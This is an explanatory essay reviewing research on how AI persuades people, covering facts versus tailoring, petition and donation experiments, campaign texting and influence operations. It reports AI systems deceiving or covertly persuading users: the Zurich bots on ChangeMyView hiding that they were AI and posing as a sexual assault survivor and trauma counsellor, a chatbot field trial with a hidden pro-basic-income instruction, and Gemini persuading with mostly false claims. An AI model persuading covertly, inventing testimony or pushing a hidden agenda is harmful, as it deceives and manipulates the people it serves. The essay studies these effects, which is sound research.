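Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, tested the common assumption that AI persuades because it adapts to each listener. They used arguments about immigration and about teachers' political views in the classroom, with 3,681 Americans. One group read a general message, and a second read one that drew on their background. A third had a six-turn conversation in which the AI argued with them. A fourth had a motivational interview, in which the AI asked questions to help them find their own reasons for changing their view.

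The effects were mostly between 2.5 and 4 points, whichever method the AI used. The experiment could have detected differences of about 2 points, so any benefit from tailoring or conversation was probably small. The interview was the least reliable method and had no detectable effect on views on immigration. It was also the only method in which the AI supplied no information or arguments of its own, which fits the finding that AI persuades less when it can't use facts.

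Other studies disagree about how much tailoring and conversation add to persuasion. Ticong, in *'Fascinating and Terrifying'*, describes research in which AI was most persuasive when it tailored its replies to the individual. In the experiments with 19 models, a 200-word message by GPT-4o moved people 6.1 points, and a conversation with it moved them 2.9 points more. In *Just the Facts*, a single message that answered the person's own reasons had about 79% of the full conversation's effect, and the difference could be due to chance.

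The amount of information might explain this disagreement. A conversation usually has room for more claims than a 200-word message, while one long message can hold most of what a person needs to hear. But none of these experiments compared a message and a conversation that contained the same number of claims. The age of the models probably doesn't explain the disagreement, because GPT-4o was hardly newer than the GPT-4 that Argyle and colleagues used.

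AI may also be more persuasive because people argue with it less. In Tomaino's experiments, people discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening, and argued back less when they thought their partner was an AI, apparently because they saw no point. In pilot studies, people rated AI as harder to persuade, and many said that it couldn't really hold an opinion or that its position was fixed. Participants who were told that the AI could be persuaded argued with it more, and it lost some of its persuasive advantage. The advantage disappeared when participants received a message they couldn't answer.

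The evidence is mixed on whether people are more open to arguments they think come from an AI. According to Stanford (2025), Tormala and Lu also found people more receptive to opposing messages labelled as AI, in their case because people thought AI was better informed and less biased. But *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* (2025) reports that suspecting AI involvement made people more critical of the arguments. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* describes the experiment in which some participants thought they were discussing their conspiracy theory with a human. Those who knew it was an AI wrote in slightly simpler language, but belief fell by about as much in both groups. Presenting the conversation as a debate didn't protect people's beliefs either.

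The subject may explain some of this. Anyone can use their own experience to defend morning exercise, so someone who argues back will quickly find new reasons. It is harder to answer a specific fact about how hot the steel in the World Trade Center became. Arguing back may therefore protect opinions better than it protects factual beliefs.

It could also help explain why the AI lost its lead when it was slowed down. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that long, rapid messages may give people less chance to evaluate claims and argue against them. Views that people haven't thought through tend not to last, so if this is right, the AI's effect should have faded faster than the human persuaders', but it didn't.

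### If false facts work too

The psychologist Tom Stafford finds it reassuring that AI persuades people with facts. Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters* recounts his argument that if persuasion requires evidence, people can be persuaded only of what can reasonably be claimed. He is right that the results reflect well on listeners, who respond to reasons more than to flattery or stories. But the need for evidence limits persuasion only loosely, because people just need something that looks like evidence. Gemini raised belief in conspiracy theories by 16 points when 89% of its claims were false.

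People can be persuaded by invented figures without being irrational. If Omar trusts a stranger's figures and can't check them, an invented statistic should persuade him as much as a real one, because he reasons the same way from both.

More surprisingly, people discounted what the AI said only slightly when they knew it was trying to persuade them. Omar's suspicion that the stranger was a campaigner removed most of the effect of the figures. But when researchers warned people that the AI would try to change their minds, belief in their conspiracy theory still fell by 9.1 points, compared with 10.9 without the warning. People may assume that an AI can take a side but won't invent its evidence. That assumption is reasonable for most chatbots, but it leaves people vulnerable to one whose owner has told it to lie.

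"Facts change minds" therefore accurately describes how people respond to arguments, but it doesn't mean that they will end up believing what is true. That depends on who supplies the claims and whether anybody answers them. In *Language models are persuasive*, Stafford points out that someone whom an AI persuades in one direction will probably hear the other side too, especially during an election. The conspiracy experiments give this some support. After GPT-4o without safeguards had argued for a theory, the researchers told participants that it had misled them, and a second AI conversation rebutted its false claims. Belief in the theory fell by 19 points, to about 6 points below its starting level.

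Those participants immediately received a correction that addressed every false claim they had just heard. In ordinary browsing, hardly anyone who reads an untrustworthy article also reads the fact-check. False claims made in a private conversation with a chatbot would be even harder to correct, because nobody else would know what the chatbot had said.

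## Experiments that follow a changed belief into attitudes and actions

The stranger who posted crime figures under Ruth's comment may mainly want her to vote for someone else. Lowering her estimate of the crime rate would be useful only if it also changed her opinion of the candidate, and eventually her vote. Researchers who have tracked these later steps find that many people accept a correction but keep the attitude it seemed relevant to. AI conversations can also get people to act without changing their attitudes much.

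### Fact-checking a candidate

*Taking Fact-checks Literally But Not Seriously?*, by Nyhan, Reifler, Porter and Wood, describes two experiments from the 2016 presidential campaign. One corrected Donald Trump's claims about crime and also asked people what they thought of him. About 4,200 people each read one of five articles. The control article was about birdwatching, and another reported only Trump's claims. The other three added FBI statistics showing a long fall in violent crime. One gave the statistics alone, another included a denial by Trump's campaign chairman, Paul Manafort, and the third included both the denial and Manafort's suggestion that people couldn't trust the FBI.

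Everyone then rated how crime had changed, with higher numbers meaning a bigger increase. In the sample from the polling firm Morning Consult, Trump's supporters averaged 4.17 out of 5 after reading his claims alone and 3.31 when the article included the statistics, a drop of about 21 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Adding Manafort's objections reversed less than half of that drop.

Trump's supporters changed their beliefs even though they disliked the correction. They rated the article less fair when it included the fact-check, and in the Morning Consult sample they also rated federal crime statistics less accurate. Ruth could likewise complain about the police figures and still lower her estimate of crime.

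Their opinion of Trump didn't measurably change, but the test wasn't very sensitive. In the earlier example, a fifth of the change in Ruth's belief about crime carried over to her view on hiring police. If a fifth of the 21-point shift had carried over in the same way, people's opinion of Trump would have fallen by about 4 points. The standard error was 3.5 points, so the experiment could easily have missed a drop of that size. The estimated changes among Trump's supporters were slightly negative, about 2.5 points in this sample and 5 in one from Mechanical Turk. The correction may have lowered their opinion of him a little, though far less than one might expect from how much it changed their beliefs.

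In the other experiment, Nyhan and colleagues asked 1,546 people to watch the first debate between Trump and Hillary Clinton, and invited them to a survey as soon as it ended. Everyone who took it read Trump's statement that thousands of jobs were leaving Michigan and Ohio. A random half also read that unemployment had fallen in both states. The correction made beliefs about unemployment more accurate among both candidates' supporters. Five days later, Trump's supporters who had read the correction were somewhat less likely to say he had won the debate, but their voting plans hadn't measurably changed.

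The month-long trial with Fox News viewers similarly produced clear changes in beliefs, small changes in attitudes and no detectable change in votes. People can rationally change a belief without much change in their attitudes or votes. A voter may support Trump because of taxes, judges or dislike of Clinton, and may have assumed all along that he exaggerates.

### The size of the immigrant population

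The political scientist John Sides, writing in Good Authority, describes a study in which Americans guessed that 28% of the population was born abroad, when the true figure was 12%. Opinions about immigration might therefore seem easier to change with facts, because overestimating the number of immigrants by this much gives people an obvious reason to want fewer.

Hopkins, Sides and Citrin (2019), in *The Muted Consequences of Correct Information about Immigration*, tested whether learning roughly what share of the population was born abroad would change people's views. In seven survey experiments over 11 years, they gave this figure to a random part of each sample. One experiment asked people to estimate the share both before and after. Those who saw the figure lowered their estimates by 6 points, and those whose own estimates were explicitly corrected lowered them by 11 points.

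People who learned the true figure were no more favourable to immigration, and they didn't reliably change their minds about its consequences or about whether the country should admit fewer people. The result was the same when the researchers corrected people's estimates of the immigrant population in their area or of the number of undocumented immigrants.

Sides suggests that people may first form an opinion of immigrants for other reasons and then, when asked for a number in a survey, give one that fits that opinion. In that case, correcting the number would not change the reasons for the opinion.

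Other facts have changed attitudes more. Sides mentions a study in which researchers also told people how well immigrants were doing economically and learning the language, and this broader set of facts increased support for immigration. The effect lasted at least a month, according to PsyPost's *Researchers uncover a simple way to positively affect attitudes towards immigration* (2020). Outrage Overload's *Maybe We Shouldn't Give Up on Facts Just Yet* briefly describes research by the social scientist Nick Stagnaro in which people who worked through a structured set of facts about gun control moved towards the middle. By contrast, the single set of graphs in Guess and Coppock's gun control experiment hardly changed policy views.

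Facts about what immigrants do, rather than how many there are, don't always change attitudes, though. In *Why Does Corrective Information Have a Muted Effect on Immigration Attitudes?*, Rovelo, Hyde and Landgrave (2025) gave Americans accurate information about how much Mexican immigrants use welfare, and again attitudes barely moved. They point to motivated reasoning and "shifting goalposts", where people who lose one reason for a view turn to another.

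An honest person with several reasons for a view can look just like someone who makes up a new reason when the old one fails. If Ruth stops believing that crime rose but still wants more police because they answer calls too slowly, an observer may suspect that she has only just thought of that reason. The best way to find out is to ask for her reasons before giving her any facts.

### Arguing against the belief that an attitude rests on

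Liu, Velez and Clifford (2025) ran such an experiment with AI in *When Information Affects Attitudes*. People told a language model about a political attitude they held deeply and the belief most central to it (the "focal" belief). The researchers then randomly assigned them to receive a factual argument, written by the model, against either the focal belief or a "distal" belief, one that was relevant to the attitude but that the person hadn't mentioned. A third group received a placebo.

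Both kinds of argument weakened the belief they challenged, and the updated summary on Liu's research page reports that both beliefs were still weaker after ten days. But arguing against the focal belief changed attitudes more, and for longer, than arguing against the distal one.

The formula from McGuire shows how this can happen even if people are equally willing to revise both beliefs. The crime figures lowered Ruth's confidence that her city needed more police by only 10 points, from 66% to 56%. Suppose she is also 80% sure that the police answer calls too slowly. She would be 75% confident that the city needs more police if they do, and 30% confident if they don't:

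0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 66%

If someone with good data on response times lowered this belief to 30%, her confidence that the city needs more police would fall to 43.5%. This drop is more than twice as large as the one the crime figures caused, for the same change in belief.

| Belief that falls from 80% to 30% | Confidence in more police before | After | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime rose | 66% | 56% | 10 points |
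| The police answer calls too slowly | 66% | 43.5% | 22.5 points |

An arguer who chooses the facts may well choose ones that the other person's attitude doesn't depend on. Fact-checkers pick claims that a politician made and official figures contradict, and researchers who study misperceptions pick numbers that many people get wrong. Neither group has much reason to expect people's attitudes to depend on what it picked. The stranger in Ruth's thread probably posted crime statistics because they were easy to find and would have persuaded the stranger. Corrections that leave attitudes unchanged are therefore weak evidence that facts in general can't change attitudes.

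The result also counts against a strong version of Sides's suggestion. If the reasons people give were only excuses for an attitude they had formed some other way, refuting those reasons shouldn't change the attitude more than refuting any other relevant claim. But people may also respond better to someone who answers what they just said than to someone who raises another point, which could explain part of the difference. Both of the study's samples consisted of people who were easy to recruit online, so the size of the effect may differ in the wider public.

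In the experiments on 19 AI models, telling an AI a person's reasons in advance made it little more persuasive, perhaps because the AIs made so many claims that some addressed the focal belief anyway. Knowing someone's reasons should help most when a writer has room for only one argument, as people usually do in a forum reply.

In a working paper summarised on the same page, Liu and Velez used AI to write audio advertisements for candidates in a hypothetical election, each tailored to a listener's demographic group, personality or most important issue. Advertisements tailored to the listener's most important issue raised support by more than 10 percentage points compared with a generic advertisement that had been among the most effective in 2024. Tailoring by demographic group or personality had mixed results. A campaign may therefore learn more by asking voters which issues matter to them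 than by collecting data on their demographics or personality.

### Getting people to sign a petition

Even a changed attitude doesn't guarantee action. *Changing beliefs or changing behavior?* (Lee and Albarracín, 2026) describes the link between beliefs and behaviour as often modest and dependent on context. *Understanding Belief Behavior Correspondence* (2025) proposes that people are more likely to use a belief to work out what to do when they already have a decision to make and when the belief is closely connected to the action. For example, believing that a petition might change a law is more closely connected to signing the petition than believing that the law is bad.

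*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments that measured both attitudes and actions, with 14,779 British adults in all. Each participant talked to an AI for about seven minutes. In the treatment group, the AI was told to get participants to sign a real petition without revealing that it was trying to persuade them. The petitions called for changes such as proportional representation, better treatment of farmed pigs and letting asylum seekers work. A control group talked to an AI about something neutral, such as recycling.

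The researchers counted people as having signed only if they then went to a separate website, entered their name and email address, agreed to receive messages from the organisation behind the petition, and clicked a button. The AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

In the first experiment, it also led people to give an extra 8 pence, about 5% of their bonus, to the organisation. They also clicked about two more times in a dull task that earned the organisation 3 pence per click, though the increase in clicks depended on the petition about child poverty.

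Attitudes changed less. In the second experiment, support for the petitions rose by 0.15 standard deviations. If the standard deviation was 28 points on a scale from 0 to 100, as assumed in the opening section, this would be a rise of about 4 points.

The versions of the AI that changed attitudes more didn't consistently get more signatures. Hackenburg and colleagues compared 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment and eight persuasive strategies in the second. The correlation between a version's effect on support and its effect on signing was 0.05 in the first experiment and 0.18 in the second, and neither differed reliably from zero.

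This comparison is between versions of the AI, not between people, so people who came to like a petition may still have been more likely to sign it. The correlations are also imprecise because there were so few versions. With 15, a measured correlation of 0.05 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5, and with eight the range is wider. But the same versions were enough to detect a strong relationship between how much people said they had learned from a version and how much it changed their attitudes, with correlations of 0.87 and 0.85. How much people said they had learned did not predict whether they signed.

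In Hackenburg and colleagues' first experiment, an AI told to give facts about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for an AI with other instructions, but the two got about the same number of signatures. In the second experiment, giving facts was among the best approaches for changing attitudes but the worst for getting people to sign.

| Strategy | What the AI did | Increase in signing (points) |
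|---|---|---|
| Combined | Chose freely among all the others | 23.7 |
| Planning | Helped people decide when, where and how to act | 21.2 |
| Stepwise commitment | Led people from shared values to an explicit pledge | 20.6 |
| Information about the issue | Gave facts, evidence and expert findings | 16.2 |

The effects of the four strategies missing from the table, which include appeals to emotion and self-image, fell between those in the last two rows. Information still worked, and the gap between the best and worst strategies was only 7.5 points. By contrast, the effects on attitudes ranged from almost nothing to 0.25 standard deviations. How the AI argues seems to matter much more for changing people's minds than for getting them to sign something.

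### Opponents changed their views, and supporters signed

The most likely explanation for these results is that the AI affected people in different ways. Attitudes changed mainly among participants who hadn't supported the petition beforehand, while the increase in signing came mainly from those who had. Hackenburg and colleagues hadn't planned this comparison, so it needs repeating. Supporters had less room to become more favourable, which could have produced part of the pattern, but the researchers checked and found that this didn't account for the result.

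Political scientists call these two effects persuasion and mobilization. Someone who already dislikes facial recognition cameras doesn't need more facts to sign a petition against them. They may never have come across the petition, or may not have got around to signing it. An AI that keeps them on the subject for seven minutes and then asks for a signature removes both obstacles. This would explain why facts about the issue added so little.

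Willingness to revise therefore matters a great deal for attitudes but much less for this kind of action. An AI collecting signatures on a petition for more police could leave the stranger in the thread alone and talk to Ruth, who already agrees. She would probably also be more willing to listen, since most people prefer to hear from their own side. Being stubborn or avoiding opponents doesn't protect people from being mobilized by an AI that agrees with them.

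*Choosing Persuasion Targets* reports that people prefer to target someone whose opinion they could change from negative to positive, because they expect this change to be larger and to affect behaviour more. Yet at least sometimes they would have more influence on people who already lean their way. Most online arguments are between opponents, so they may be aimed at the people least likely to act as a result.

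### Raising money against professionals

Hackenburg and colleagues' last experiment comparing AI with expert humans was on donations. They recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, the same fundraising firm as before, which had worked for the charity Save the Children for seven years. Participants had a text conversation with a canvasser or an AI, typically for ten minutes, and could then donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. A control group talked to an AI about something non-political.

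The researchers told the AI, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, to explain what individual donations achieve, instead of giving it general facts about child poverty. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6% of the bonus and the AI raised them by 21.3%. The AI's lead was 14.7 points, or about 15 pence per person, with a plausible range of 11 to 18.

The AI persuaded more people to give than the canvassers did, by 6 percentage points, but most of its lead came from larger gifts. Participants also rated the AI higher on all seven persuasive techniques the researchers asked about, especially helping them plan how to act. Since the AI was rated higher on everything, the ratings may partly reflect a good general impression of it, and they don't show which technique raised the money.

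About four and a half months later, Hackenburg and colleagues gave the participants another £1 and the same choice. This time neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect, so the conversation had apparently not made people more generous donors. The AI's lead was 1.4 points, with a plausible range from 2.2 points behind to 5.0 ahead.

However, fading matters less for actions than for attitudes. If an opinion changed by a chatbot drifts back within months, little of the effect remains, but a donation stays with the charity and a signature stays on the petition. The people who signed had also agreed to receive emails, so the organisation could ask them for something else.

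### How little the actions cost

Participants gave up very little by donating or signing here. They donated part of a pound they had just received, while AppcoUK's real donors to Save the Children had given an average of about £36 each. Signing meant filling in a short form, and anyone who regretted it could ignore the emails. Many people will do a small favour for a cause they like when asked, but they may be much harder to persuade when a decision means giving up time, money or friends.

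The setting also made it easy to act. The survey presented every participant with the petition or the donation, whereas a person who agrees with a chatbot at home still has to find the petition and remember to sign it. In the petition experiments, participants who had just heard an AI recommend signing may also have guessed that the researchers wanted them to. This is less of a worry than it is for answers on a rating scale, because signing required a real name and email address, but it is still possible.

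Hackenburg and colleagues accept that the actions were undemanding, and want future studies to test others, such as vaccination, diet and large or repeated donations. Voting is another obvious action to test. Choosing a candidate takes little effort once a person is in the polling booth, but most people habitually vote for one party, and campaigners who spoke to voters before general elections had no detectable effect on their choice. The petition results are better evidence that an AI could get a candidate's existing supporters to vote than that it could win over the opponent's supporters.

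## Tests of AI persuasion outside paid studies

Outside paid studies, people are most likely to encounter a persuasive AI while doing something else, such as arguing on a forum, getting help with a budget or reading their texts. Researchers and campaigns tested persuasive AI in all three settings between 2024 and 2026. On ChangeMyView, where posters ask for opposing arguments, AI comments were much more persuasive than human ones. A chatbot that worked its arguments into everyday conversations had almost no effect on people's views, and very few voters replied to campaign texts that offered a conversation with an AI.

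### Secret comments on ChangeMyView

From November 2024 to March 2025, a team from the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments on ChangeMyView without telling the posters or the moderators. *Can AI Change Your View?*, the team's summary of the experiment, describes a largely automatic process. Software picked out new posts that an AI could answer without information about events after 2023, and randomly assigned each to one of three versions of the AI. The first version received only the post. The second also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which a separate AI had guessed from the poster's last 100 posts and comments. The team trained the third on comments that had earned deltas, the marks posters give to replies that change their view.

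For each post, the AI wrote 16 drafts and another model picked a winner through a knockout tournament. A researcher checked the comments for harmful content, and a semi-automated account posted the winner after a delay of around 15 minutes.

| Who wrote the comment | Share that earned a delta | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| AI with personal details | 18% | 13% to 25% |
| AI with the post only | 17% | 12% to 23% |
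| AI trained on successful comments | 9% | 5% to 14% |
| Human members | 3% | 2% to 3% |

In the older records that Tan and colleagues studied, about 30% of discussions with at least ten replies from challengers produced a delta. A single comment from the better versions of the AI earned a delta more than half as often as all the challengers in such a discussion did together. The comparison is rough because the two studies selected discussions differently.

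The comparison between versions of the AI is the most reliable part of the study because the team assigned the versions at random. The success rate was about one percentage point higher when the AI used personal details, a difference that could be chance and is consistent with the small benefits of tailoring in the survey experiments. The version trained on successful human comments had roughly half the success rate of the others. It used only GPT-4o, while the others drew on three models, so the training may not be the cause. Still, the AI evidently didn't need to imitate the forum's successful commenters.

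### How good was the human comparison?

Human challengers were not randomly assigned to posts. The human figure is an average over everyone who replied directly to a poster, including people who quickly wrote a couple of sentences, whereas the AI always posted the best of 16 drafts. The software also directed the AI towards posts it could answer.

Careless human comments can't fully explain the AI's lead, because its two better versions also had higher success rates than about 96% and 98% of experts, meaning active members who had already earned at least 30 deltas. Early replies do better on this forum, but the team reports that the AI's lead remained after adjusting for how quickly it replied.

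Another problem is that the AI could invent a life story. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*, the AI's accounts posed as a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. First-hand experience is evidence, so a poster who believes such a story has good reason to give it weight. Human members can lie about themselves too, but presumably most don't. Some of the AI's advantage may therefore have come from false testimony rather than better arguments.

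The team also had to discard more than half of the 1,061 posts it commented on because posters or moderators later deleted them, leaving 478. If stubborn posters were more likely to lose or delete their posts, the remaining posters would be unusually persuadable. If none of the discarded posts had produced a delta and the three versions lost posts at the same rate, the success rates would fall to about 8%, 8% and 4%. The first two would still be well above the human rate, while the third would be close to it.

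So the AI probably did beat the average member, but the margin is uncertain. These posters had also asked strangers to challenge them and agreed to consider the replies. The AI hid that it was an AI, but it didn't need to hide that it was trying to persuade them. Its success is good evidence that an AI can persuade people outside paid studies when they want to hear the other side, but no evidence that it could persuade people who don't.

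### What became of the study

The moderators told members about the experiment in late April 2025. The researchers had broken the forum's rule against AI-generated comments and had experimented on people without their informed consent. In a statement that Simon Willison quotes on his blog, the researchers apologised for breaking the rule but said the subject was important enough to justify doing so. The moderators replied that other researchers had already studied the risk extensively, and that nobody needed to experiment on people without their consent.

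A university spokesperson said in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* that the ethics committee had told the researchers the experiment would be "exceptionally challenging" and recommended changes, but that its decisions weren't binding. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the university stood by its approval of the study but gave the principal investigator a warning. Reddit banned the accounts and said it was making formal legal demands.

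The researchers dropped plans to publish their results. The committee hadn't insisted on this, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. In Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, the university says the researchers made the decision themselves and the committee intends to review such studies more strictly. The public therefore has a summary of the findings but no full paper that could settle the questions about deleted posts and the human comparison.

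### A chatbot with a hidden instruction

Many more people use chatbots for everyday tasks than post their opinions on a forum to have them challenged. The company that runs a chatbot could tell it to promote a policy during those tasks. In May 2025, xAI's Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. That was too clumsy to stay hidden, but people might not notice a subtler attempt.

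Kalla, Yamil Velez and Julian Nikolovski tested such an attempt in a field experiment reported in November 2026. They built a chatbot service with web search, voice and other features of popular chatbots, and emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. The 4,423 who enrolled used the service for about four weeks so that they could get used to it and come to trust it. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 of the active users to three groups.

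| Group | People | For eight weeks | In the final survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stealth | 1,422 | A chatbot that argued against their view when it saw an opening | A chat about autumn |
| Single conversation | 632 | An ordinary chatbot | A chat with an AI that openly argued against their view |
| Control | 1,106 | An ordinary chatbot | A chat about autumn |

The subject was universal basic income, a regular, unconditional cash payment to everyone. Kalla and colleagues chose it because few Americans have firm views about it and it connects to everyday topics such as jobs and money. The chatbot had a hidden instruction to add one or two sentences for its side, at most once per conversation and only where they fitted naturally. If Ruth had been in the trial and asked for help with her household budget, the reply might have included a remark in favour of a basic income.

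Participants got $4 for each week they had at least ten conversations, so this wasn't quite ordinary use. But they could talk about whatever they liked, whereas survey experiments assign a topic.

Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved attitudes 0.034 standard deviations towards the chatbot's side (standard error 0.018), or just over 1 point on a scale from 0 to 100. One overt conversation moved them 0.36 standard deviations, or about 12 points, close to what Hackenburg and colleagues found in Britain.

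Kalla and colleagues also treated one question about paying every adult citizen $1,500 a month as a yes-or-no vote. Stealth persuasion shifted the vote by 1 percentage point, with a plausible range of -1.6 to 3.7, where a negative number means a shift away from the intended side. The single conversation shifted it by 21 points, with a range of 17 to 25.

### Few openings, and little effect when they came

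Stealth persuasion could have failed because the subject seldom came up or because the arguments did little when it did. Both happened.

The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of the stealth group's conversations, and 40% of the group never saw a mention. Five weeks into the study, only a third had seen one, so the researchers added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the homepage. They estimate that without these additions, it would have taken another 11 weeks for 60% of the group to see a mention.

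The chatbot would have had even fewer chances to persuade people on other political subjects. Economic problems came up in 1.8% of conversations, the war in Iran in 0.7%, immigration in 0.3% and abortion in 0.04%. About 0.7% concerned the midterm elections, although the trial ran during the campaign. Kalla and colleagues also cite Anthropic figures for the last week of September 2026, when about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude were about elections or voting, and users asked for a voting recommendation in about 0.01%.

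The researchers estimated the arguments' effect on people who came across them by dividing the effect on the whole group by the share of people it could have come from. Being assigned to the stealth group raised the share who came across at least one argument against their own view by 51 percentage points. (This is lower than 60% partly because some mentions didn't argue the assigned side.) If only those people could have been affected, the effect on them was 0.034 ÷ 0.51, or about 0.07 standard deviations.

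The effect on exposed people is still only about a fifth of the effect of the overt conversation. Low exposure therefore explains roughly a factor of two in the tenfold gap, and the weakness of the arguments explains the remaining factor of five. The effect on exposed people could be anywhere from zero to 0.14, but even 0.14 is far below the overt conversation's 0.36.

The arguments were probably weak because they were short. The sentences that named basic income totaled a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the overt chat. An AI's persuasiveness seems to depend heavily on how much information it supplies, and one or two sentences in a reply about something else can't contain much.

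Timing also favoured the overt conversation, because the researchers measured its effect straight afterwards, while a stealth argument could be weeks old by the final survey. Among people whose conversations offered an opening for the subject in the day before the survey, the estimated effect on those exposed was 0.14. This is only weak evidence that the stealth effect faded, because those people selected themselves by what they chose to talk about. The team had planned another survey four weeks later but cancelled it because the stealth effect was so small, so nobody knows how long the overt effect lasted. If the overt effect had faded like the one in Chen and colleagues' tuition study, where 5 of 13 points remained after a month, it would have fallen to about 0.14, still four times the effect on the stealth group as a whole.

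To test whether more mentions would have helped, the researchers replayed each person's earlier conversations and predicted how many openings that person would give the chatbot. The third with the most predicted openings later averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but their views shifted no further. This is evidence against the fear that small nudges add up, though an average of fewer than two conversations in eight weeks is a poor test of what dozens might do.

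Secrecy doesn't seem to have been the obstacle. In July, before the main trial, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media and mental health with the chatbot. It was told to argue to some that social media is good for mental health and to give others a balanced account. As in the main trial, it was also told to hide its aim. The one-sided version moved attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations. The effect was 0.10 after three weeks and no longer detectable after nine. A hidden agenda can apparently work when people spend time on its subject, but they seldom do in ordinary use.

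A determined company could go further than the researchers did by training the model to be more persuasive instead of just adding an instruction, steering it towards biased sources, or letting it raise politics more often. But people have firmer views on many political issues than on basic income, and the participants knew that they were in a study and might see persuasive messages.

### Did users notice?

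On a 5-point scale, the stealth group rated the chatbot 0.13 points higher than the control group did for trying to persuade them, and 0.12 points higher for bias. They were also slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it, but they didn't use it measurably less during the trial, when they were paid to use it.

Kalla and colleagues conclude that stealth persuasion could drive customers away. But someone would have to compare hundreds of users with hundreds of others to see a difference this small, and a company's customers don't have such a comparison. The overt chat was far more obvious. It scored about 1.5 standard deviations higher than the chat about autumn on whether it was trying to persuade. An outside auditor is more likely than any single user to catch a stealth campaign, because an auditor can send the same questions repeatedly and see whether the answers change.

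### Texting voters

In the 2026 midterms, some campaigns used AI chatbots to talk directly with voters. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, who called himself "personally pretty against AI" but used chatbots to text voters. Campaigns give the chatbots approved material and instructions for engaging people. A chatbot can hold thousands of conversations a day, recording what voters care about and sometimes trying to change their minds.

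Most voters never start a conversation. Tadepalli, citing CBS News, writes that one campaign got replies from 1.7% of the voters it targeted. Other figures are similar:

- In Wisconsin's Supreme Court race, a group supporting Chris Taylor texted more than 1.1 million voters it had identified as undecided. It told Wisconsin Public Radio that over 10,000 responded, or about 0.9%.
- The companies behind one AI texting service reported a 2% response rate for a campaign of nearly 71,000 texts, which brought in 115 donations, according to TelcoNews.
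- Marty Santalucia, of the texting firm Vector Political, says in NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* that 5% to 10% of people respond. But the firm had sent 2.5 million texts and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, which is about 1% of texts. Both could be true if it texted each person several times.

These rates are a poor measure of the AI's skill, since a human writes the first text in almost all cases and the AI takes over only if the voter replies. The companies in TelcoNews boasted of a peak response rate of 4.77% and called it nearly five times the industry standard. That puts the standard at about 1%, so most of these AI campaigns did about as well as ordinary political texts, or slightly better. Texting itself may limit the response. A woman in Cleveland told NPR that she gets up to five political texts a day, that they leave her "super, super annoyed", and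 that she can't tell who is sending them.

Reports differ on how long people keep talking. Tadepalli writes that 10% to 20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more. Santalucia gives NPR the same range, but for people who exchange ten or more texts, which could take a few minutes. It would be surprising if that many people stayed for an hour, and the claim needs better evidence than a second-hand report.

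Suppose a campaign texts a million people, 1.7% reply, and the AI persuades 13 of every 100 who reply, as Chen and colleagues' chatbot did with paid participants. The campaign would gain about 2,200 supporters, or 0.2% of the people it texted. That could decide a very close race. But 13 in 100 is a generous estimate for people who may send one reply and leave, and none of these campaigns has reported a randomized test of whether the texts changed anyone's vote.

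### Adverts and election results

Tadepalli reports that campaigns also spent at least $187 million on AI-generated adverts in the midterms, about 90% of it by Republicans. Republicans lost badly, and polls in key races underestimated Democrats by about four points. Tadepalli takes this as a sign that AI persuasion didn't work, since successful persuasion should have helped Republicans beat their polls.

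The disappointing results of these adverts are weak evidence about how well AI conversations persuade. "AI-generated" describes how a campaign made an advert, not how the advert persuades. A campaign that uses AI to save on actors and editing may end up with an ordinary advert, and a video can't answer a viewer's objections as a chatbot can.

Spending wasn't random, either. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) describes Republicans turning to AI to defend majorities that were already in danger. A party that expects to lose may try new methods and lose even if they help. If the adverts had gained Republicans one point while other events cost them five, the polls would have missed by the same four points. And polls miss only persuasion that happens after people answer them. If an advert won over a voter in September, an October poll would already count that voter as a Republican.

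These effects are also too small to see in election results. A four-point polling error would hide both the 1-point shift from eight weeks of stealth persuasion and the 0.2% from the texting example. For the same reason, if Republicans had beaten their polls by four points, nobody could have attributed the difference to AI.

The adverts may even have done harm. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* describes a study in which researchers added AI disclaimers to real and fake videos. Viewers paid closer attention to videos with noticeable disclaimers but distrusted them more and were generally less receptive to their message. This may mean labelled AI adverts persuade less, but it isn't evidence about adverts that viewers don't recognise as AI.

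### Persuasion that nobody has found

Foreign governments and others who run covert influence operations have no reason to label their AI-written content. Since 2024, OpenAI has published reports on operations that used ChatGPT and were run from countries including Russia, China and Iran. The first report covered five operations. Tadepalli notes that none of them scored above 2 on the six-point Breakout Scale, which measures how far an operation spreads. None had gained a real audience. Many operations had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

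These operations failed before anyone had to judge their arguments, as most campaign texts do. But five operations from 2024 are poor evidence about what newer models can do. They also include only operations that OpenAI caught, and a skilled operation that runs a model on its own computers would never appear in OpenAI's records.

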